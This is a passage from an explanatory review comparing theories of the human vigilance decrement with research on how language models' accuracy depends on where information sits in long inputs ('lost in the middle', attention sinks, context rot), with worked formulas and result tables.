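Over the session, conflicting arrows interfered more with responses, and hits fell. Hits fell faster in the third of people whose control weakened most than in the third whose control weakened least or improved, and a second dataset of 340 people showed the same difference. But the correlation between the two declines was only −0.14, so they shared about 2% of their variation between people. Hits fell significantly even among people whose control had not weakened.

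The correlation probably understates the connection, because random error in a measure pulls its correlations towards zero. Each person's change in control was measured as a trend in small differences between reaction times, and Luna and colleagues report that this measure was unreliable. Even so, if weakening control were the main cause, we would not expect people with steady control to show a clear decrement. Luna and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Satterfield and others tired people's executive control before a watch and found no effect on the decrement.

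It is also unclear why control should weaken when capacity does not. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people settle into a less effortful way of working because targets are so unlikely to appear. Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract.

### The value of doing something else

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes a more definite reason. A person's attention and working memory can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them on one task means giving up other uses. People experience this opportunity cost as effort. When the alternatives seem more valuable than the task, people shift their attention to them, often without deciding to. Daydreaming is always available and immediately rewarding. As *Feeling the force* explains, the theory predicts that if the reward for a task is fixed,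 the balance of cost and reward worsens over time, and people withdraw effort.

If observers have withdrawn effort but still have the capacity, an incentive should restore their performance without rest. Hopstaken and colleagues kept people at a task for two hours, during which performance declined and their pupils responded less and less to the stimuli. Both recovered when the researchers offered an incentive. Reteig and colleagues announced an unexpected payment after an hour, but performance recovered only partially. This could mean that some capacity had been depleted, or that the payment was too small.

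Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested whether the right payment could prevent the decline. Photographs faded into one another every 0.8 seconds, and people pressed a key for city scenes but not for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. The same laboratory had already found that paying people for each correct response improved performance overall but left the decline unchanged. The researchers thought motivation might have fallen because less and less money remained to be won.

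They therefore compared two schemes, each starting with $18. In one, every wrong press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, only one mountain, outlined in green, affected the money, and pressing for it lost the full $18. They told participants that this mountain would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes. Four groups of 18 people did two sessions each, and the table gives the average change in sensitivity (d′) per minute.

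| First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Many small losses | −0.07 |
| No money | −0.11 | One large loss | −0.003 |
| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

Sensitivity stayed level in all three groups that faced the large loss in their second session. When the large loss came first, sensitivity declined as usual in one group and did not decline significantly in the other. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a new task makes extra demands, which may deplete something that a practised task does not.

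The scheme was meant to keep the stakes constant, but it may have raised them as the task went on. If people expected the green-edged mountain at a random moment in a 12-minute task, the chance of it appearing in the first minute was one in 12, which put an average of $1.50 at risk. After nine minutes without it, the chance of it appearing in the next minute was one in three, which put $6 at risk. People who had done one session had a better idea of how long the task would last, which may partly explain why the scheme worked more reliably the second time. The comparison therefore does not show that constant stakes prevent a decrement.

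It does show that people can keep up their performance for ten minutes on a task that normally produces a clear decline. This is hard to explain if depletion is the only cause, although ten minutes is much shorter than a radar watch. Stakes may matter at work as well. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study that found no fall in sensitivity over time among people reading mammograms, where a miss can be fatal.

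Helton and Russell reply that Kurzban and colleagues criticize the wrong theory. Helton and Russell understand depletion as affecting the particular processes a task uses, not a general supply of willpower. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not by itself explain why money should restore performance after two hours.

### Learning that signals are rare

Observers may also report fewer signals because they have learned how few there are. Practice trials often contain many signals, so people begin a watch with too high an estimate of the rate. They correct it as the watch goes on, and someone who believes signals are rare has good reason to want more evidence before reporting one.

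Signal detection theory gives the size of the adjustment. To make as few errors as possible, an observer should report a signal whenever one is more likely than not. Let p be the share of events that the observer believes to be signals. The evidence must then favour a signal by at least (1 − p)/p to one. For two bell curves with centres a distance d′ apart, the logarithm of this ratio grows in proportion to the distance from the midpoint, and the best cutoff is

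c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Many people shift their cutoff less than this formula recommends. In probability matching, observers adjust their cutoff until the share of events they report equals the share they believe to be signals. The table shows how each policy affects an observer with a constant d′ of 2.32 when one event in ten is a signal.

| Observer's policy | c | Hits | False alarms | Share of events reported |
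|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizes errors, but believes that half of events are signals | 0 | 88% | 12% | 20% |
| Knows the true rate and matches it | 0.66 | 69% | 3% | 10% |
| Knows the true rate and minimizes errors | 0.95 | 58% | 2% | 7% |

An observer who starts out expecting too many signals and then learns the true rate will therefore miss many more of them, even without becoming tired, bored or less able to see them. The decline may also reinforce itself, because observers without feedback can estimate the rate only from the signals they notice, and each miss makes signals seem rarer.

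Expectancy explains why the criterion becomes stricter, and why Baddeley and Colquhoun found a larger change when signals were rarer. It also fits Mackworth's finding that feedback prevented the decline, since observers who are told about every miss can keep an accurate count. It does not easily explain the effect of rest, because people do not forget in half an hour how rare the signals were, and it cannot explain why lapses become more common.

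### Rare targets in visual search

The best evidence that rarity alone causes misses comes from a different kind of task, visual search, in which a person decides whether a cluttered picture, such as an X-ray of a suitcase, contains a target. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

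*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of pictures or fewer. It also reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't account for all of these misses, because some tumours and weapons are hard to see however often they appear. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

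These experiments compare rare targets with common ones, not late performance with early, so the misses are not themselves a vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the pictures stay on the screen until the searcher moves on, whereas the signals in a typical vigilance task vanish. Searchers can therefore also miss a target by giving up too soon. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually lowers both hits and false alarms and shortens the search when no target is present. This suggests that searchers adopt a stricter criterion and become readier to stop looking.

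The results of attempts to reduce these misses also support the expectancy explanation. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger effect than reward, although paying more for some targets than for others did improve detection of rare ones.

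Mind wandering may contribute here too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 60 people who searched for targets present on either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that it was the main reason they missed the rare ones. If that is right, people miss rare targets partly because they have less reason to keep their minds on the search.

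### An agent that pays for attention

All of these theories treat inattention as a failure of some kind. Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention When You Need*, asked instead how an ideal observer should behave if attention takes effort. Attention here means looking at the world more closely, which an observer can choose to do. It is unrelated to the attention weights of a language model.

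In their model, time passes in steps of 120 milliseconds. Each trial begins without a signal, and at every step there is a 2.4% chance that one will start. A signal lasts three seconds on average. At each step the agent chooses an amount of attention, a, and receives an observation that reads either "signal" or "noise". The observation is correct with probability

σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

With no attention the observation is a coin toss. When a is 1 it is right 73% of the time, and when a is 3 it is right 95% of the time. The agent pays for attention according to

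C(a) = c₁ · a^c₂

Here c₁ sets the overall size of the penalty and c₂ sets how steeply it rises with intensity. The agent gains 15 points for correctly reporting a signal and loses 5 for a false alarm. It keeps a running estimate of the probability that a signal is present, and Matthew and colleagues computed the best policy for every value of this estimate.

The best policy always varies attention over time. If the penalty for attention is proportional to its amount, so that c₂ is 1, the agent does best to alternate regularly between complete inattention and brief, close checks. The estimated probability of a signal rises while the agent waits. Once the estimate is high enough, the agent checks once. If it sees nothing, the estimate drops almost to zero and the wait begins again.

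When c₂ is 2 and the penalty coefficient has its standard value of 0.2, one close look with a = 3 incurs a penalty of 1.8, whereas three looks with a = 1 incur 0.6 in total and provide as much evidence if they all agree. The agent therefore starts with a low value of a and raises it only while the evidence continues to point to a signal. The agent switches from rhythmic checks to this gradual increase when c₂ is about 1.7.

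Matthew and colleagues also simulated agents that spread the same average attention evenly over time. One in eight of these agents lost points overall, and the typical agent among the rest earned less than half as many points as the ideal agent. The rhythmic agents checked more often when a hit was worth more, when signals were brief and when signals were common.

The model thus explains some lapses, since an observer who looks away between checks may be using effort sensibly. Under the model, observers should check more often when a hit is worth more, as the experiments with money suggest, and less often when signals are rare, which fits the results from visual search.

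The model does not explain the vigilance decrement as it stands. The penalty for paying attention, c₁, is constant, and the agent knows the true signal rate from the start, so it behaves the same way in the second hour as in the first minute. Matthew and colleagues suggest adding fatigue as a gradual rise in c₁. Expectancy could also produce a decrement, because an agent that began by overestimating the signal rate and then corrected its estimate would check less and less often even if c₁ stayed constant. The model also assumes that attention can change instantly and without penalty. Its signals, unlike the double jumps on Mackworth's clock, last long enough for an agent to look away and still catch most of them.

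### Several causes at once

Recent reviews mostly combine these explanations instead of choosing one. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no theory so far accounts for the whole decrement, and that it arises from an interaction among control, motivation, opportunity costs, mind wandering, the surroundings and the limits of the brain. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* likewise treats energy, the appeal of other activities and the limits of mental processing as constraints that operate together. In this model, another constraint is that the processing units responsible for effort weaken with use.

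The decrement probably does have several causes. Depletion does not explain why paying people improves their detection without rest, expectancy does not explain why rest improves it, and people detect fewer targets even when their executive control holds steady. But a theory with half a dozen causes can fit almost any result unless it specifies how they combine.

*Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024), from researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, is one attempt to do so in a form a computer can simulate. It builds on an earlier model in which gaps of tens of milliseconds interrupt a person's processing and become more common with time. That model reproduced a rise in slow responses from 1% to over 5% during a simple reaction task. The newer framework adds motivation, estimated from fast electrical activity at the front of the brain. It fitted people's responses at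 least as well as the earlier model, but the electrical activity alone did not track the slowing of their responses.

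## How a language model's use of information depends on its position

During a watch, people miss more of the signals that come late. Many language models instead use information best when it is near the start of the context (primacy) or near the end (recency), and less well when it is in the middle. Researchers call this U-shaped pattern "lost in the middle". Its strength depends heavily on the model, the length of the input and the task.

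### The experiments that named the pattern

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a set of short Wikipedia passages followed by a question. The 2,655 questions were real Google searches, and only one passage in each set contained the answer. The researchers used a search system to find other passages that seemed relevant, then moved the passage with the answer to different places in the set. They counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

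The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when given 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens. The last two columns show the percentage with no passages and with only the passage containing the answer.

| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
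| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was in the first. That lower score was slightly worse than its score with no passages at all. Most of the drop had already occurred by the fifth passage, so the "middle" that the model used poorly covered most of the input.

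The other models fit the name less well. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct had U-shaped results, but only four or five points separated their best and worst positions. LongChat-13B did better mainly when the right passage was at the start. All four models did much better with the right passage alone than with 20 passages in any order, so position explains only part of their drop in performance.

Moving the answer changes its distance from the question but not the length of the input. Distance alone cannot explain the results, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer was in the passage farthest from the question.

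Liu and colleagues also tested simple lookup by giving models a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair was in the list, but several other models again did worst when it was in the middle. With 300 pairs, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window found only 45.6% of the partners at its worst position. When the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it, the same model found all of them. This helps because causal masking lets a model use the request while processing the pairs only if the request comes first. But the same change barely helped with the Wikipedia questions, so those failures had some other cause.

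### The change near the window's limit

Later studies disagreed about whether the U-shape was real. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that the studies that found it had mostly used inputs of up to 6,000 tokens, while a study that used about 100,000 tokens did not find it. They suspected that the effect depended on the share of the context window that the input filled.

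They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each input contained a few simple facts, such as "Julie is younger than Julian" and "Samantha is younger than Julie", written into a short story. Irrelevant text filled the rest, until the input took up between 6% and 100% of the window. The facts came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. A retrieval question asked about something the text stated, while a reasoning question required the model to combine facts. The researchers measured both advantages against the middle:

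primacy = accuracy at the beginning − accuracy in the middle

recency = accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle

When both are positive, the results form a U. This pattern was strongest while the input filled up to half the window. Beyond that, primacy fell steeply and the U disappeared, because accuracy dropped at the beginning rather than improving in the middle. Recency persisted, and on retrieval questions the beginning became worse than the middle. In a nearly full window, accuracy therefore tended to be highest at the end, lower in the middle and lowest at the beginning.

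Half the window is 4,000 tokens for the smallest window and 64,000 for the largest, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed. But three positions are too few to show how far each advantage extends into the input.

Position seems to matter mainly because it affects whether the model finds the facts. When a model had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, it got 72% to 82% of the reasoning questions right, compared with 35% to 52% when it had not. After a correct retrieval, some models reasoned almost equally well wherever the facts appeared.

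### Recent models

On straightforward questions, the effect of position has become small. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-document test like that of Liu and colleagues on eight newer models, with 500 questions per language. In English, the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, by 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's difference amounts to about ten questions, and some difference between the highest and lowest of five scores would arise by chance. Most models' scores still formed a faint U-shape across positions. The DeepSeek models' curves were flatter when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

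The new test was also easier because the other documents were random, rather than ones that seemed relevant but lacked the answer. This probably explains only part of the improvement, since when Liu and colleagues tried random passages in 2023, their models became more accurate but still did worse when the answer was in the middle. The improvement is also less complete outside English. For example, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic.

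The effect of position is again much larger when the surrounding text resembles the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long input. The rest of the input was other problems, either with worked solutions or without answers. The table shows the percentage of 50 problems that each of four models solved when the input was 8,000 tokens long and the other problems had no answers.

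| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle | Problem in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 100 |

When the other problems came with solutions, moving the target problem to the middle of an input of this length changed accuracy by at most eight points. Even at 64,000 tokens, accuracy changed by no more than four points for three of the four models, though it fell by 32 points for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

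DeepSeek-V4 thus appears almost unaffected by position in one test and strongly affected in another, but the tests involve different tasks. A model given a page of unanswered problems has to work out which one to solve, and users usually put their request last. Some of the models' errors may come from solving the wrong problem rather than failing to find the right one. Zhang and colleagues compared only the middle with the end, so their results don't show whether there is a primacy effect.

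### How the ends gain influence before training

Some researchers trace the U-shape to the design of the transformer, and a simplified calculation shows how it could arise. Before training, queries and keys are random, so each token spreads its attention weights about evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Suppose a network does nothing else and its input has four tokens.

In one layer, the fourth token takes 0.25 from each of the four. In a second layer it again averages four vectors, but each of these is now an average too. The first token makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the result is

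(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52

The fourth token appears only in its own vector, where its share is a quarter, so its final share is a quarter of a quarter, or about 0.06. Causal masking favours early tokens because their contents can reach the final vector by more routes.

Transformers also have residual connections, so a layer adds its result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. This preserves some of each token's own contents, which favours the last token because the model uses that token's vector to predict what comes next. The table shows how the two effects combine, using illustrative figures that do not describe a real model.

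| What each layer does | Share of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, one layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Averages, two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Keeps half of the token's own vector, two layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Keeps half, 24 layers | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Keeps 95%, 24 layers | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

In an untrained network with two layers that each keep half of the existing vector, the shares form a U. The U depends on the number of layers and how much of the vector each one keeps. With 24 layers that keep half, almost everything comes from the first token, but the U returns if each layer keeps 95%.

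Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the general case. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of a long context, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After H layers of pure averaging, the density of influence on the last token is

influence(x) = [ln(1/x)]^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this is 1 everywhere. With two layers, it is 4.6 at a point 1% of the way through the context, 0.7 at the midpoint and close to zero at the end. Residual connections add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token, where α is the share that each layer takes from the average.

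Chowdhury then tested this on the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B architecture, with random parameters and inputs of 2,048 tokens. He measured how much a tiny change at each position altered the final token's vector. The results formed a lopsided U that closely matched the theory, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 networks also produced a U-shape.

The U-shape remained in the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. Training also added sharp peaks in influence. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents, these peaks appeared where one excerpt ended and the next began.

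These measurements concern influence, not accuracy. A token with little influence on average may still determine the answer when a question requires it. Chowdhury acknowledges this limit and accepts that training might overcome the bias.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They estimated the balance between old vectors and attention for each layer instead of assuming a fixed balance. They then compared the influence their theory predicted with what they measured, across 30 combinations of models and text collections. The error was the average distance, as a share of the context, that the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence.

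This error was 0.09 with the estimated balance, 0.60 when every layer kept half of the old vector, and 0.62 without residual connections. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) covers the case without residual connections. It predicts that influence in a very deep network collapses onto the first token, which does not happen in real models.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the link to accuracy for later work. Their results suggest that the balance between layers matters as much as the presence of masking and residual connections. Huan and Yuan (2026) used a different mathematical method in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* and reached a compatible conclusion. They found that neither masking nor residual connections alone forces a U-shape, and they gave conditions under which one appears.

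### Position encoding and attention sinks

Other explanations start from position encoding, the means by which a model represents the order of its tokens. A method called ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows with distance, so the score becomes

s(i, j) − m · (i − j)

where m is a fixed positive number. Nearby tokens then get more weight. Rotary position encoding, a more common method, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on position, so that their product depends on the distance between the two tokens. Engineers have often blamed the loss of the middle on the way this method weakens distant tokens, and have modified it to reduce the effect.

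Removing rotary encoding from Chowdhury's untrained network did not change the U-shape, as expected, because a random vector is still random after rotation. The result shows that the U-shape can arise without position encoding, but the encoding may still affect it once training has given queries and keys a structure. In the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues, any encoding that favours recent tokens shifts influence towards the end.

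Attention sinks may contribute to primacy. These are tokens, usually the first in the context, that receive a large share of the attention weights although they carry little meaning. A common explanation is that the weights must add up to 1, so an attention head has to assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sinks can form without training data that favours the beginning. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports sinks on the first token in two-layer networks that had no position encoding and were trained on data that favoured no position.

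In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the attention sinks in GPT-2-style models to three components that act together. But models that lack any one of these components also develop sinks, so different models probably produce them in different ways.

Chowdhury overstates his theory when he presents it as the true origin of attention sinks. A sink is a large attention weight within one layer, and it may pass on little information. In his untrained network, every layer spreads its attention weights about evenly, so no layer contains a sink. The first token instead gains its influence gradually over many layers.

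*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews related accounts in which trained attention weights favour both ends of the input, whatever those ends contain. One of these accounts gives the shallow layers a critical role. Chowdhury describes an experiment in which Hsieh and others estimated how much of the attention weight came from position alone and subtracted it. The models then made better use of the middle of the input. This is more direct evidence that the bias affects performance than a match between two curves, because the researchers changed the suspected cause.

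Comparisons between model architectures suggest that the advantages for information at the beginning and end of an input have partly separate causes. *Mixing Matters* (2026) tested families of models that combine information across tokens in different ways. All of them had an advantage for the end of a ten-document input, but the advantage for the beginning depended on the family. The results are exploratory, and the layout of the prompt changed the effect of position as much as the choice of family did.

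### The same curve in human recall

The closest human counterpart to this pattern comes from research on memory. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then report as many as they can, in any order. They tend to remember the first and last words best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect, so a graph of recall against position in the list is U-shaped. Liu and colleagues noted the resemblance and found it somewhat surprising, because a language model's attention mechanism can in principle retrieve any token in the context equally well.

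Free recall and the test given to language models both ask about material that came earlier, so free recall is a closer match to that test than the clock test is. Detection on the clock test fell as the watch went on, but in free recall the last items are among the best remembered. Free recall still differs from the models' test because people must remember a list that is gone, while everything in a model's context remains available to it.

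Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in their own *Lost in the Middle*, describe research that treats both ends of the human recall curve as sensible adaptations. Recent information is more likely to be useful again, and human forgetting follows a curve similar to the rate at which topics recur in news, emails and social media posts. For primacy, a theoretical analysis found that when all the items on a list matter equally, people can recall the most by concentrating on the beginning.

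### What training adds

Salvatore and colleagues tested whether similar demands could produce the U-shape in models. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to produce the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to produce only the last one to seven items, as a cue specified. A third task combined the two.

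After training on free recall, all three models recalled nearly every item. Their primacy appeared mainly in the order of recall, because they tended to start with the first item and work forwards, as people do. After training on running span, they best recalled the items closest to the end. The task nearly guaranteed this recency, since it never required recalling early items and always required recalling the last one.

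The combined task produced a U-shape in both GPT-2 models. Llama-3.2 1B still recalled almost everything, but sometimes began at the start of the list and sometimes at the end. The researchers got similar results when they replaced free recall and running span with a task closer to ordinary language-model training, filling in a missing stretch of a sequence. Accuracy was high throughout when the missing stretches came from anywhere in the sequence. Mixing in stretches from near the end produced a U-shape, although only a slight one in Llama.

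To test whether a model's architecture also mattered, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list strictly in order, showed strong primacy. T5 is an encoder-decoder model in which each input token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. It did not show strong primacy and was about equally likely to start recall at any position in the list. Primacy in this task therefore seems to require both a task that demands the whole list and an architecture that processes the list in one direction.

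The researchers also disrupted the layers that contained strong attention sinks. Free recall got worse, especially for the first item, and the GPT-2 models no longer showed a U-shaped curve on the combined task. Performance on the running span task hardly changed. Disrupting a whole layer removes more than its sink, but when the researchers disrupted attention to other positions, recall got worse only near those positions.

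### How architecture and training combine

The two explanations are partly compatible. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the built-in bias can't be overcome, and Salvatore and colleagues think that design contributes to primacy. The explanations differ mainly on what training does. Chowdhury thinks ordinary training fails to remove a weakness that was already there, while Salvatore and colleagues see the U-shape as an adaptation to what training requires.

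Several results suggest that architecture makes a model tend to favor certain positions and that training determines how much this affects accuracy. The GPT-2 models in the free recall experiment had causal masking and residual connections, yet they learned to recall items from all parts of the list. A list of 64 nouns is far shorter than a typical context, but training has also helped on longer inputs. *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) describes a model that its developers trained to answer questions wherever the relevant documents appeared. When they shuffled the documents in standard tests, every model they compared did worse, but theirs declined the least.

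The change near the window's limit also suggests that training plays a part. In the averaging model, a token's influence depends on how far through the input it is, and the size of the window is not part of the calculation. Masking and residual connections therefore do not explain why primacy fades once the input fills half the window. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models see mostly short texts in training, or that short texts themselves favour certain positions. They did not vary the training data, so this is a hypothesis.

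An older result fits the idea that it matters whether an input's length is familiar from training. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Within that length, its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points. On longer inputs, its scores followed a U-shape across positions. Causal masking cannot explain the U-shape, because the model's encoder does not use it.

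Architecture is also not enough to predict the curve for an individual model. When Liu and colleagues compared Llama-2 models of three sizes, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, favoured only information at the end of the input. The 13-billion and 70-billion models also favoured the beginning. Further training on instructions and human feedback cut the 13-billion model's gap between positions from about 20 points to about 10, but barely changed the largest model's. Among the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, the larger ones were mostly less affected by position. Greater size may first allow a model to use distant text at all and later help it use all positions more evenly.

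Researchers could separate the two causes more clearly by training identical networks to retrieve information mostly from the middle of long inputs. If the networks then did best in the middle, the built-in tendency would matter little in practice. If they still did better at the ends, the tendency would be hard to remove, and changing the design might work better than adding more data.

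## How longer inputs and competing text reduce accuracy

Experiments on position move a fact around inside an input of roughly constant size, but adding text can also lower accuracy, even when the fact stays in a favourable place. Some of the added text often resembles the fact the model needs, and researchers disagree about how much of this loss, known as context rot, comes from the competing text and how much from the number of tokens. Engineers usually attribute it to length. If they are right, deleting any 10,000 tokens should help, but if competition is the problem, deleting one outdated sentence may help more.

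### How added text dilutes attention

The softmax formula allows for both. If the token that carries the needed fact has the score s*, the fact's share of the attention weight is

a* = exp(s*) / [exp(s*) + Σ exp(s(j))]

where the sum runs over the scores s(j) of all the other tokens.

Suppose the fact scores 14 points above each of 32,000 neutral tokens. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the neutral score to 0. Each neutral token then adds 1 to the denominator, and the fact adds e^14, or about 1.2 million. The fact's share is 1.2 million divided by 1.232 million, or 0.97. One rival with the same score as the fact adds another 1.2 million and cuts the share to 0.49. Four such rivals cut it to 0.20. Even a rival that scores two points lower than the fact gets as much weight as 163,000 neutral tokens.

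Neutral text does little harm in this example only because the gap between the scores is so large. The table also shows the fact's share for smaller gaps.

| Score gap | 1,000 neutral tokens | 32,000 neutral tokens | 1 million neutral tokens | 32,000 neutral tokens and one equal rival | 32,000 neutral tokens and four equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
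| 12 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

With a gap of 10, the fact's share falls by more than half when neutral text grows from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, even with no competing text. The share stays constant only if the gap grows by about 0.7 points (the natural logarithm of 2) each time the amount of neutral text doubles.

The calculation treats all neutral tokens as equally irrelevant, but in real text their scores vary. A longer text is more likely to include a neutral token that happens to score high, so the effects of length and competition are hard to separate completely. The formula also gives only an attention weight, so experiments are needed to find how small that weight can get before a model's answer changes.

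### Context rot in 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that developers don't have to put everything into the context. The company therefore had a commercial interest in finding that long contexts work badly, but it published the code for its tests.

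Most of the tests were versions of "needle in a haystack", in which researchers hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it. Models score almost perfectly on the usual version, where the question and the sentence share most of their words. Chroma wrote eight sentences for each question, some closer to its wording and meaning than others, and tested them at eight input lengths and 11 positions. In short inputs, the better models succeeded even with the loosely related sentences. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and fell faster for those sentences. The formula predicts this faster decline if a looser match means a smaller score gap, but Chroma did not measure attention. The sentence's position made no notable difference.

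Chroma then added competing text. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. The competing sentences gave advice from a college professor or a high-school classmate, the college classmate's worst advice, or advice the narrator no longer believed. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the losses grew as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often replied that the text contained no answer, whereas GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong one. Both errors lower a model's accuracy score, but they are very different for someone relying on the model.

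Even the tests without added competing text did not isolate the effect of length. Chroma deliberately chose questions about writing, a common theme of the surrounding essays, so longer inputs also contained more remarks about writing. Chroma checked that none of these remarks answered the question, but a sentence can attract attention weight without answering it.

In one comparison, Chroma changed only the order of the sentences in the surrounding text. The models did better with the sentences in random order than with the original, coherent text. Chroma had no explanation for this, but the result means that token count cannot fully predict the loss of accuracy.

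In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about earlier conversations with a user. They received either the relevant parts, about 300 tokens on average, or a full history of about 113,000 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting a model reason before answering improved its results on both versions, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it did. The full history included messages that only seemed relevant, so this test too changed both the length of the input and the amount of competing text.

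### Blank and hidden filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to test the effect of length without competing text. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and adding up three of 50 listed numbers. As a separate check, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

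With essays as filler, recitation held up much better than problem-solving. At about 7,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding numbers had fallen 59 points from 96%, while its recitation score had fallen only eight points. Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues next used blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task. In one example, a model correctly restated that x2 was 100 and that x3 was x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, it concluded that it could not work out x3 because the value of x2 was missing.

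Finally, they masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The hidden tokens still counted toward position numbers. By position number, the evidence was therefore up to 30,000 tokens from the question, with no visible text in between. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
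|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
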